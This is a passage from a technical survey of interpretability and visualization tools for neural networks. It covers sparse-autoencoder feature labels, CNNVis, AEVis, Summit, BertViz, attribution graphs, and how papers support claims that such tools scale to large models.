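All three scores run from 0 to 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Differences between them can be useful. For example, if a feature responds to the word "the" in mathematical texts and its label is "mathematics", the detection score may be high while the fuzzing score is low.

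A high detection score can still exaggerate how well a label predicts a feature's activity. Suppose the language model correctly classifies 90% of the passages that activate the feature and 90% of those that don't. On a test with equal numbers of each, its score is 0.90. But suppose the feature is active in only one of every 1,000 ordinary passages. Out of 100,000 such passages, the model would flag 90 of the 100 active ones and 9,990 of the inactive ones, so fewer than 1% of the passages it flagged would activate the feature.

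The passages that do not activate the feature are also a random sample, so most are unrelated to the label's topic. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge would probably score well with the label "San Francisco", because few random passages mention either.

### How often labels fail

Feature labels can be wrong, too broad or too narrow. Recent studies measure specific kinds of labeling failure, but not the share of bad labels in a whole dictionary of features.

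*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used a language model to judge new explanations of features against existing automatic labels. People then examined 100 explanations that the judge had scored as zero. The explaining model was wrong in only 27% of these cases. The original label was poor in 43.5%, the judge made a mistake in 11%, and the feature was active too rarely to characterise in 18%. Because the sample included only explanations scored as zero, the 43.5% figure does not estimate how many labels are bad overall. It does show that an explanation can score badly because it is better than the automatic label.

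Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether a feature labelled with a topic responds to that topic in other words, languages and scripts. The study used 300 sentences and Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, then checked reworded English and two versions of Serbian. Serbian has both a Latin and a Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert one to the other without changing the words. The table gives the share of cases in which the feature was inactive:

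| Layer | Reworded English | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on every version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier except the Cyrillic one. Labels from two language models gave almost the same results, and a manual check found that the labels mostly fitted the examples that activated each feature most strongly. The labels therefore describe something real, but they do not show where a feature stops responding.

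Karne recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence. A feature that was active only earlier in a reworded sentence would count as a miss, so some of the misses may come from changes in word order. This is less of a problem for the comparison between scripts, where the words and their order are the same, so the gap at layer 53 is good evidence that the script affects these features.

A label may also name just one of a feature's meanings. *MetaSAEs* (2026) gives the example of a feature active on both baked cookies and browser cookies. The paper's training method, which penalises features that other features can reproduce, separated the two senses.

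Labels based on the strongest examples can miss what a feature does the rest of the time. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge, so its name gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that features are less specific at weaker activations, where this one responds to other San Francisco landmarks, but they argue that the strongest activations influence the model's behaviour most. That is a reasonable defence of the name when explaining large effects, but an auditor who uses the feature to detect mentions of the bridge would also pick up the weak activations.

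A random sample of 385 labels is enough to estimate the overall error rate within five percentage points, 95% of the time, whether the dictionary has 16,000 features or 34 million. At one minute per label, checking the sample would take less than seven hours. But it would not reveal which of the other labels are wrong. An error rate of 10% would mean more than three million wrong labels in the largest Claude dictionary.

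DECODE tries to find individual failures. Three language models label each feature independently, and the tool treats their agreement as a sign of reliability. The user examines selected features and assigns each to a category, such as "well-explained" or "missed context". A classifier trained on those decisions then categorises the remaining features. Kim and colleagues applied this to 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9b with three experts. The method lets users categorise many more features than they examine, but it assumes that features with similar scores and activation statistics have the same problem. The three language models may also share a bias and agree on a wrong label, so Kim and colleagues combine agreement with other scores.

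### Starting from a map, a list or a query

Even if every feature had a perfect label, a user could not read them all and would need somewhere to start. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval et al., 2025), an interactive article from Google's PAIR group, shows a map of a whole dictionary of features. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu et al., 2025) starts from a prepared list of concepts, and *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen et al., 2025) starts from a user's query.

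| | Map | Concept list | Query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Hussein and colleagues | Yan and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
| Dictionary | 16,384 features from Gemma Scope | About 65,000 features in each of 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 features in each of 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B |
| Evaluation | None reported | Example cases | Two usage scenarios and a study with 12 students |

To make the map, Hussein and colleagues labelled the features automatically, placed them with UMAP and coloured them by cluster. A language model also wrote a label for each cluster. Users can hover over a dot to read its label or search for a term. The map shows that many of the features concern programming, which someone searching only for "plants" would not discover.

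The map can include every feature in its own dictionary but none from other dictionaries, so a map of one Gemma-2-2B layer would leave out 96% of the features in the table's 26-layer set. Adding more dots would not solve this. The largest Claude dictionary would have 13 dots per pixel on a 1600 × 1600 pixel canvas, and distances between clusters would still be unreliable because UMAP distorts them.

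Yan and colleagues avoid drawing the whole dictionary. They use one list of 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals, and another of 1,683 academic subjects. For each concept, the tool retrieves features whose labels have a similarity above 0.5 to it, measured between vectors that represent the two texts. It then draws the features in two ways. One is a UMAP projection, and the other is a graph made by a method called ball mapper:

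1. Choose some features as centres and draw a ball of the same radius around each in the original space, so that every retrieved feature is in at least one ball.
2. Draw each ball as a node.
3. Join two nodes if their balls share a feature.

By default, the tool shrinks the balls until none contains more than five features. The graph can therefore keep together neighbours that UMAP separates. In one case, two features related to music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space but not on the UMAP map, and the graph placed them in the same node. But with at most five features per node, a layer of 65,000 features would need at least 13,000 nodes, so the graph also needs a short list of features.

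The concept list limits what the user can discover. A list of foods and mammals, or of academic subjects, would be unlikely to lead a user to a feature for sycophancy, such as the one Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. A mislabeled feature may stay below the 0.5 threshold even if its concept is on the list. Matching by label can also retrieve the wrong features. A search for "fox" consistently returned features about Fox News. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the quality of the labels, and they did not test the tool with users.

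ConceptViz lets users choose their own concepts. The user types a query, and a language model suggests clearer wording. The tool compares the query with every label and ranks the layers by how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest features each contains. After choosing a layer, the user sees its features on a UMAP plot with 10, 30 or 90 clusters. Each feature's position comes from the text of its label, so a wrong label misplaces the feature and hides it from searches.

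Users can then check how a feature behaves. In one example, a search for plants led to a feature labelled as plant-related. A plot of its example passages included one that used "plant" to mean a factory, which activated the feature strongly but had little similarity to the label. Users can also enter new text to see where the feature is active, or add the feature's direction to the model's activations and watch how the output changes.

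ConceptViz can list the features that are active on a chosen token, regardless of their labels. After finding a superhero feature, one user selected the names of superheroes and discovered another feature that responded to entertainment franchises, including Harry Potter, but not to Hercules. However, the user had to think of superheroes first. Users won't see a feature that is unrelated to every query and text they try.

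All 12 students in the study had experience in language model research. They first had to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", then explored a topic of their own. Their average ratings of ConceptViz ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. Li and colleagues do not report how many students found a suitable feature or how long they took, and they did not compare ConceptViz with another tool. The ratings suggest that people with relevant experience liked using it, but do not show whether it helps them find features they would otherwise miss.

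Li and colleagues also say that the interactive parts ran smoothly with up to one million features, but they give no response times. The students worked with 16,384 features per layer, so their experience doesn't show whether people could find their way through a million.

### Features that split as dictionaries grow

A larger dictionary may split a topic into several features where a smaller one has a single feature. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary, two related features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The best size depends on the question. Somebody who wants to know whether a text concerns San Francisco needs only the one feature in the smallest dictionary, but would have to find and combine all eleven in the largest.

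Some splits do not follow a meaningful boundary. In feature absorption, a general feature is inactive in some arbitrary cases where it should apply, and a more specific feature is active instead. The activity penalty, which helped to find the chess feature in the earlier example, can cause this. Suppose a layer represents "animal" as (1, 0) and whatever is particular to dogs as (0, 1), so a text about a dog gives (1, 1). Reproducing this vector takes a total activity of 2 with two separate features, but only 1.41 with a single feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71). Training can therefore favour a "dog" feature that includes "animal", leaving an "animal" feature that is inactive on dogs.

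Kim and colleagues call a similar case "incoherent splitting", in which two features divide one concept arbitrarily. For example, each might respond to a different set of mathematical terms, with no clear distinction between the sets. Each feature would look sensible alone, so a user has to compare pairs of features to notice the problem. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and one of 34 million has more than 500 trillion. DECODE reduces the work by offering users only pairs with similar directions.

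Supporters can reply that splitting lets users choose a level of detail. Smaller dictionaries tend to contain broad features and larger ones specific features, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features*. The dictionaries for Gemma 3 use Matryoshka training, which is designed to capture several levels of detail in one dictionary. This addresses the need to choose a level in advance, but the boundaries between broad and specific features may still not make sense.

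Splitting also does not always get worse as dictionaries grow. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) treats learned features as "molecules" made of simpler "atoms". In its example of a family of features for the prefix "a", small and large dictionaries have one feature that covers the whole family, but medium-sized dictionaries do not. If this pattern is common, results from one dictionary size could be misleading about other sizes.

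*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes choosing a sparse autoencoder's size as matching its number of features to the number of concepts in a layer. If there are too few features, some concepts are missing or several share one feature, and if there are too many, some features may be dead. However, nobody has an independent count of a language model's concepts to use as a target.

### What a dictionary leaves out

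Even the dictionary of 34 million features was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Across elements, cities, animals and foods, rare concepts were less likely to have their own features. The trend suggests that capturing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with roughly a billion live features. Reading that many at ten seconds each would take almost 1,400 working years.

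A dictionary can represent a concept without having a dedicated feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" could together identify New York City, but this does not help a user who searches the labels for "New York City". The three Claude dictionaries also reconstruct the model's activations incompletely. They explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% may lie outside anything a user can inspect.

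Larger dictionaries may not be enough to solve this. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in its mathematical model, SAEs generally cannot fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. The paper proposes a different weighting of the reconstruction error and reports that it made features easier to interpret. Even imperfectly recovered features can help explain some of what a model does.

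The best way to test whether the model uses a feature is to change its activation. When Templeton and colleagues raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but its activation never gets that high on ordinary text. A more realistic test took features that were active at their normal strength and switched them off while the model predicted how a man who wanted to be alone would feel. The two features with the most influence on the answer "sad" were one about wanting to be alone and one about sadness. This is better evidence that the model used them, though for only one prompt. Researchers can link such features across layers in a graph to trace how they affect each other.

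Features that predict an outcome may have little control over it. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) used eight datasets to find features that helped predict whether a model would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. Changing these features shifted the model's preference between right and wrong answers more than changing random active features did. However, the answer rarely changed, and the effects varied with the order of the options and the prompt's format. A ConceptViz user who changes a feature and sees the expected result should therefore repeat the test with other wordings before concluding that the feature controls the behaviour.

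## Layers and the connections between them

A tool that shows how a model gets from its input to its answer has to draw the layers and the connections between them. The connections fill the screen before the layers do. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons have 4,096 × 4,096 connections, or about 16.8 million. Drawing each connection as a line one pixel wide and 100 pixels long would take as many pixels as there are on about 800 screens at 1920 × 1080. A matrix with one pixel per connection would still take about eight screens.

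The layers need far less space than the connections between them. A network with 100 such layers fits on one screen as a column of boxes, each about ten pixels high, but it has 1.7 billion connections. Doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the number of connections, while doubling the width of every layer quadruples it. Tools for large networks therefore have to merge connections or leave most of them out.

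### Clusters and bundles in CNNVis

In *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016), the CNNVis tool merges them. It treats an image classifier as a directed acyclic graph, in which the nodes are neurons and every edge runs from the input towards the output. The tool then simplifies the graph in six steps:

1. Divide the layers into groups at the pooling layers, and show one representative layer per group. The user can expand a group to see the rest.
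2. Calculate each neuron's average activation on the images of each class. With ten classes, ten numbers describe the neuron.
3. Cluster the neurons in a layer that have similar numbers, and choose a few near the centre of each cluster to represent it.
4. Draw each cluster as a rectangle filled with the image patches that activate its neurons most. The user can switch to a matrix of average activations, with a row per neuron and a column per class.
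5. For each pair of clusters in neighbouring layers, average the positive weights and the negative weights separately, so that they do not cancel out.
6. Find sets of clusters in which every input cluster has a similarly strong connection to every output cluster, and route these connections through a small rectangle between the layers.

If two layers of 4,096 neurons have 20 clusters each, step 5 reduces 16.8 million connections to at most 800, one positive and one negative for each of the 400 pairs of clusters. If five input clusters each have strong connections to the same six output clusters, step 6 replaces 30 links with 11. CNNVis hides weak connections unless the user asks for them.

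Computing time was also an obstacle. An existing algorithm took less than 0.1 seconds to pack 15 rectangles but more than an hour to pack 25, and a cluster can have hundreds of neurons. Liu and colleagues therefore split large clusters and pack each part separately.

The averages in steps 2 and 5 hide differences. A neuron that detects wheels and one that detects windscreens may have similar averages for every class, since cars and lorries have both, and CNNVis would then put them in the same cluster. Users can correct some mistakes of this kind. One expert noticed a neuron for patches of colour among neurons for stripes and dragged it to a better cluster. But users can't tell from an average weight that it hides a strong connection. If 4,999 positive connections between two clusters have a weight of 0.01 and one has a weight of 1, the average is 0.0102, barely above the 0.01 it would be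 without the strong connection.

### What the CNNVis case studies found

The case studies used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The base network had ten convolutional layers and an error rate of 11.33%. An expert compared it with variants of different depths and widths:

| Variant | Error | What the expert saw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 convolutional layers | 11.94% | More clusters in the top layer that mixed classes |
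| 20 convolutional layers | 14.77% | Consecutive layers with almost only positive weights, which suggested redundancy |
| 4 times the width | 12.33% | Lower-layer neurons that detected almost the same thing |
| A quarter of the width | 17.39% | Top-layer clusters that mixed cars with lorries |

These observations are consistent with the error rates but did not reveal the problems. The wide network's losses on training and test images already showed that it fit the training images too closely, and CNNVis helped the expert find layers to narrow. The test of width may also be smaller than it sounds, because Liu and colleagues report four times as many parameters for this network, while four times as many neurons per layer should give about sixteen times as many.

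CNNVis was more useful to a second expert, whose network had stopped improving during training. He had spent a long time printing debugging information and had given up. In CNNVis, he coloured the connections by how much their weights were changing and saw hardly any change outside the top two layers. He then coloured them by weight and found that nearly all the weights were negative. Each layer's inputs were zero or above, so negative weights produced negative sums, which the network replaced with zeros. Neurons that output zero receive no updates, so training had stalled. The expert added batch normalisation, which rescales the sums before negative ones are set to zero, and the error rate fell to 9.43%.

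This is good evidence that an overview of connections can reveal a widespread fault, but weaker evidence that CNNVis helps people find individual connections, because the fault affected most of the network. A table with the share of negative weights in each layer would probably have revealed it too. Both experts had also helped design the tool.

### One image at a time in AEVis

Another way to simplify the graph is to keep only the neurons that matter for a particular prediction. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced AEVis for this purpose. It helps experts study adversarial examples, which are images altered almost imperceptibly to make a network misclassify them.

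AEVis looks for a small set of neurons F that preserves the network's prediction for an image x. It minimises

(p(x) − p(x; F))² + λ|F|²

where p(x) is the original prediction, p(x; F) is the prediction with only the neurons in F, and λ sets the penalty for a large set. The chosen neurons and their connections form a datapath. Choosing the most active neurons would be simpler but can mislead. For a photograph of a sheepdog with a ball, the most active neuron detected the ball.

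Liu and colleagues applied AEVis to ResNet-101, a network with 101 layers. The first view shows about 50 layers, favoring those where the datapaths of normal and adversarial images differ. The tool wraps the chain of layers across the screen like lines of text and avoids splitting the network's building blocks where possible.

The number of layers can also limit a visualization. Liu and colleagues say that in networks with thousands of layers, the layers of interest would not fit on one screen once the user zooms in. They suggest a mini-map, which would show users where they are but would not make more layers visible. At 50 layers per screen, a network of 1,000 layers needs 20 screens. Scrolling through them is inconvenient but feasible, unlike inspecting millions of connections.

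Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) extended AEVis in a paper with the same title and repeated the warning about thousands of layers. Their version draws three datapaths as curves that move together or apart from layer to layer. In one case, the network misclassified an altered photograph of a panda as a guenon monkey. The altered photograph's curve separated from the original's and merged with the curve for a real monkey. An expert traced the error to a neuron that detects black-and-white boundaries but did not respond to the outline of the panda's ear. The explanation is plausible, but nobody restored that neuron's activation to test whether the network would then classify the image as a panda.

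The panda may not be typical either. Cao and colleagues searched for the same pattern in adversarial examples from 100 classes, comparing each example with the five most similar images of the class it was mistaken for. They found an average of 0.209 patterns per example, or about 4% of comparisons. Their test required the shift to continue through the last eight layers, so it may have missed weaker versions.

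Different datapaths can also explain the same prediction. In a six-layer network, Cao and colleagues found two almost equally good datapaths for one photograph of a deer, each including a different neuron that detected the deer's head. An expert who saw only one datapath might conclude that its head-detecting neuron was essential, although the network had a substitute. The 2020 version favours neurons that the compared images share, which makes comparison easier but can make the images' datapaths look more alike than separate searches would.

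### One class at a time in Summit

Explaining one image at a time does not show what a network has learned about a whole class. *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) combines the images of a class into one graph. Hohman and colleagues say CNNVis did not scale to large datasets with many classes. For ImageNet, for example, its activation matrices would need 1,000 columns per cluster.

Summit draws graphs for InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet. It builds each one as follows:

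1. For every image of the class, record the most active neurons in each layer, stopping when they account for 3% of the layer's total. Count how many images each neuron appears in.
2. For every image and every neuron, record the five neurons in the previous layer that contribute most to it. Count how many images each connection appears in.
3. Combine the counts into a graph, which typically has a few thousand nodes and a few hundred thousand edges.
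4. Score the nodes with Personalized PageRank, an algorithm that gives a node a high score if strong connections link it to other important nodes.
5. In each layer, keep the highest-scoring nodes until they account for 7.5% of the total score.

Scoring one class takes about 30 seconds, and a workstation with eight graphics processors prepared all 1,000 classes in less than a day. The user chooses a class from a list or a UMAP map and can hide less important nodes with a slider.

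The graph for "tench", a kind of fish, contained many neurons for hands, fingers and people. Hohman and colleagues looked at the training photographs and found that most showed a person holding the fish. Reading one class summary was enough to uncover a problem in the data. But the researchers did not switch off the hand neurons to measure how much the network depended on them.

A neuron can be active often without being important. Hohman and colleagues found five neurons that were highly active whatever the image showed, including one that responded to the image's frame. They removed these neurons and regenerated all the graphs. Irrelevant neurons that are active for only a few classes would be harder to notice.

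Counting connections separately can also create paths that few images use. Suppose the edge from "hand" to "hand holding fish" appears in 60% of tench photographs, and the edge from "hand holding fish" to a later neuron also appears in 60%. Both edges might appear together in as few as 20%, but the graph would still show a continuous path, and a reader may take it for the network's usual route to "tench".

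Summit displays one class graph at a time. Hohman and colleagues compared black bears with brown bears by finding the nodes their graphs shared, and left interactive comparison of several graphs to later work. With 1,000 classes, a user needs some other way to decide which pairs to compare.

### The 144 attention maps of BERT

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have connections that change with every input. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between the tokens of a text. A head computes a query vector qᵢ for the token that receives information and a key vector kⱼ for each token that might supply it. The weight of token j for token i is

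Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum covers all the tokens that i can draw on. A text of n tokens therefore gives each head an n × n attention map, and each row adds up to 1.

BERT-base, a Google model from 2018, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so it produces 144 attention maps for each text. Together, these maps contain 57,600 weights for a text of 20 tokens and 37.7 million for a text of 512 tokens, the most that BERT accepts.

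BertViz, which Jesse Vig released in 2019, can show all 144 attention maps in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Each thumbnail lists the text's tokens down both sides and joins them with lines that are stronger where the attention is greater. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, a thumbnail gets at most 160 × 90 pixels. If the text has 20 tokens, each gets at most 4.5 pixels of height, which is enough to draw a line but not a readable word, so the user has to enlarge a thumbnail to read it.

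The grid works well for comparing broad patterns. The lines are parallel and slanted if every token attends to the one before it, and they form a fan if every token attends to the same punctuation mark. A reader can quickly find the heads with these shapes and see which layers they are in.

Subtler comparisons are harder, because the 144 maps form 10,296 pairs and two heads that look alike in a thumbnail may attend to different words. Each grid covers only one text, so the reader needs more grids to check whether a pattern is typical. Tracing paths through several layers is harder still, as there are 12¹², or 8.9 trillion, ways to choose one head from each layer. GPT-3, a much larger model from 2020, has 96 layers of 96 heads, so its 9,216 thumbnails would be 20 × 11 pixels each.

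An attention map shows which tokens a head draws information from, but not what information it moves or whether later layers use it. A display with more pixels would make the maps easier to read but would not add this missing information.

### How an attribution graph represents one prompt

Hohman and colleagues called Summit's class summaries "attribution graphs". The term now often refers to a different kind of graph, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) of Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. This kind uses learned features instead of neurons to trace how a language model produced its next token.

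The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder predicts a feed-forward block's output from the activations that enter it, rather than reconstructing one set of activations as a sparse autoencoder does. The feed-forward block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later blocks, which shortens paths through the graph.

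A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the feed-forward blocks. Ameisen and colleagues tested a version with ten million features on an 18-layer model. Its most probable next token matched the original model's for 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not raise the figure.

The replacement model's output differs from the original's half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining particular answers. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back in. They also fix the attention weights, and the divisors that rescale activations, at their values in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

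The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the transcoder's errors and the possible output tokens. An edge from a source s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. If a feature has an activation of 2 and a connection strength of 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the target. The sum of all the incoming edges determines the target's activation.

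In one example, the 18-layer model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to features that promote "DAG".

### Pruning the graph

About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep the parts of the graph with the most influence on the output:

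1. Take the absolute value of every edge, then scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1.
2. Add up the influence along paths of every length, B = A + A² + A³ + …, where A contains the direct edges and A² the paths with two edges.
3. Rank the nodes by their total influence on the output, and keep the highest until they account for 80% of it.
4. Rank the remaining edges in the same way, and keep 98% of their influence.

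If the "Digital" features supply half of the input to a feature that promotes "DA", and this feature supplies 40% of the input to the answer, the path carries 20% of the influence on the answer. Because the method uses absolute values, it also keeps nodes that inhibit the answer.

Pruning typically removes nine out of ten nodes but reduces the explained behaviour by only 20%, according to Ameisen and colleagues. That percentage is relative to the full graph for one prompt, which already contains uninterpreted errors and unexplained attention weights, so it does not mean that the remaining graph explains 80% of the model.

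A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers make it readable by grouping features with similar roles into supernodes. For example, three features for the word "digital" respond to it in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. The final diagram of a few labelled boxes therefore depends on human judgement, and the 20% figure does not account for anything lost in the grouping.

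In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding a graph took them a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words. They were specialists judging their own method, so other readers might need longer or succeed less often.

### Automating the work and adding attention

Later tools have made attribution graphs easier to produce. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program, builds them for any model with a trained transcoder, displays them in a browser, and lets users change features to test an explanation.

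*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* addresses the slow work of grouping features. It measures how features respond to prompts with varied concepts and groups the ones that behave alike. On two graphs about capital cities, these groups were easier to interpret, by the paper's measures, than those from geometric clustering. They had an average replacement score of 0.53 and a completeness score of 0.83.

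The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes through features rather than errors. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens, with influential nodes given more weight. The replacement score can be much lower than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. If 83% of the input at each step came from features, then over three steps only 57% of the influence would pass through features at every step. Two graphs on similar subjects are too few to show that automatic grouping works in general.

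Frozen attention is a more basic weakness. In the graph for the acronym example, "National" had little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affected where the model directed its attention. The method cannot show such effects, so a reader could easily conclude that the word hardly mattered.

In July 2025, researchers at Anthropic published an extension that explains attention weights in terms of features. The score for a pair of tokens is the product of a query and a key. Both are sums of contributions from features, so the score breaks down into contributions from pairs of features. If each token has 100 features, each head has 10,000 feature pairs for a single pair of tokens. The extension adds an explanation the graph lacked, but it makes the graph even larger.

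### From one prompt to the whole network

There is much better evidence that a pruned graph summarises a model's calculation for one prompt than that it shows how the network works in general. Someone who claims that the graph explains the model might mean either.

Ameisen and colleagues tested their summaries by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted. Reversing the features for each word in the acronym weakened the features for its first letter. In a similar test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to add 36 and 59. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final digit 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit but added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final digit 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

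The results mostly agreed with the graphs, which is good evidence that the selected features affected these answers. However, the researchers also kept attention fixed during the tests, so the tests could not reveal mechanisms that work by redirecting it. A successful test also does not show that a graph is the only good summary, because a model may have other features that can do the same job, as with the two datapaths for the deer.

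A summary of one prompt can still be valuable, since an engineer investigating a wrong answer may need to know only which features contributed to it. Describing the whole network requires far more graphs. If every pruned graph had 500 nodes and no two graphs shared a feature, it would take 20,000 graphs to show each of ten million features once. At three hours per graph, reading them would take 30 working years, and the reader would have seen each feature in only one context.

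Researchers can instead study connections that do not depend on the prompt. For a source feature i and a later feature j, Ameisen and colleagues calculate a virtual weight Vᵢⱼ, which measures how strongly the output of i points in the direction that activates j. Ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs. Many large weights are also meaningless, because they connect features that are never active together. For example, many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games were to features with no clear relation to games.

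To remove such connections, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the features are active together:

Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here E is the average over a collection of texts. This made the connections of the games feature easier to interpret, but the result depends on the texts as well as the network. The formula also misses suppression, because if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together and the result is zero. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure handles inhibition badly and can give great importance to connections with tiny virtual weights.

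Claims about a narrow task are easier to support. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activity across all two-digit problems. Some features responded to the last digits of the two numbers and others to their approximate size, and later features combined the two to find the sum. A reader can check this account against every problem, but most uses of a language model have no complete list of inputs to check.

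## How papers report the limits of their tools

Papers about explanation tools give size limits on very different grounds. The frame rates of Embedding Atlas come from a test, but the confusion wheel's limit of 20 classes is its designers' own estimate. Anyone who wants to use a tool on a larger model needs to know which kind of evidence a paper offers:

| What the paper gives | Example | What it tells the user |
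| --- | --- | --- |
| A measured limit | Embedding Atlas drew 4 million points at 60 frames per second, but only 25 frames per second above 10 million | Where effort becomes too high under the test's conditions |
| A stated limit | The confusion wheel can show up to 20 classes | What the designers expect |
| A demonstration at a single size | Twelve students used ConceptViz with 16,384 features per layer | That people could use the tool at this size |
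| Silence | The abstract of MLMC calls the tool scalable but gives no number of labels | Nothing about size |

ConceptViz both states a limit of one million features and reports a demonstration with 16,384. The demonstration shows the effort required at only one size, so it doesn't show how steeply effort rises with size or where it becomes too high.

### Finding the size at which readers fail

In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured a limit on how well people can read networks drawn as dots joined by lines. Summit and attribution graphs also use this form, although the networks in the study did not represent AI models. Twenty-two people with a background in computer science looked at 42 networks of 25 to 175 nodes. For each network, they had to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes and count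 the nodes on it, or answer "unsure".

The limit depended on how many links the network had per node:

| Links per node | Nodes at which most answers were wrong or "unsure" | Links in the drawing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 75 | 300 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 |

Readers failed at 200 to 300 links in all three cases, which suggests that the number of links predicts the limit better than the number of nodes does. These figures are approximate because the graph sizes increased in steps of 25 nodes. Even so, a pruned attribution graph with tens of thousands of links is far above this range.

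The choice of measure also mattered, because response times alone might have led a designer to conclude that dense drawings scale well. In the densest networks, response times did not rise with the number of nodes, probably because participants soon saw that the task was too hard and gave up. Pupil dilation and most measures of brain activity rose with difficulty and then fell.

Yoghourdjian and colleagues could find the limit because their pilot studies had identified a network size that was easy and one that was too hard. To keep each session under two hours, they tested only one type of network. They also did not let participants interact with the drawings, so a tool that highlights a node's neighbours might have a higher limit.

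*Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of experiments on network drawings, found that researchers seldom address size limits directly. They seem to assume that certain sizes are usable and test their techniques within that range.

### Scalability claims in 127 papers

Richer and colleagues studied how visualization papers support their claims about scalability. They started with 3,394 papers presented between 1990 and 2020 at IEEE VIS, the field's main conference. An automatic filter kept the 157 papers with a word beginning with "scalab" in the title, abstract or keywords. The researchers then removed 30 that mentioned scalability without discussing it, which left 127.

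Four of the researchers developed a coding scheme from 32 of the papers, and the other two used it to code the whole set. For each paper, they recorded what grows, what kind of effort that growth requires, what "scalable" means there, how precisely the paper relates effort to size, and what evidence it gives. They also assigned each paper to one of four scenarios: algorithms, parallel computing, visual scalability, or perception and cognition. The two coders' agreement score was 0.72 (1 is perfect), which is conventionally considered substantial.

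Visual scalability was the most common scenario. A typical paper on it introduced a design to reduce clutter, argued that the design would handle more data, and showed a case study with one or a few datasets. Papers on algorithms more often varied the size and reported the results in tables or plots. Across all scenarios, very few papers gave a formula for effort. Seven papers claimed scalability but did not clearly connect the claim to their results.

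Only five papers fitted the perception and cognition scenario, and all five included experiments. Richer and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may have missed papers of this kind. For example, a paper on how many colours people can distinguish need not contain the word "scalable".

The filter also makes the survey unsuitable for estimating how many papers don't mention size. It kept about 5% of the conference's papers, and *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026) reports that only 2% use a keyword related to scalability. But limits can appear in a paper's body without appearing in its abstract or keywords. The 127 papers also cover all kinds of visualization, so the results may not hold for explanation tools.

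### A closer look at 52 tools

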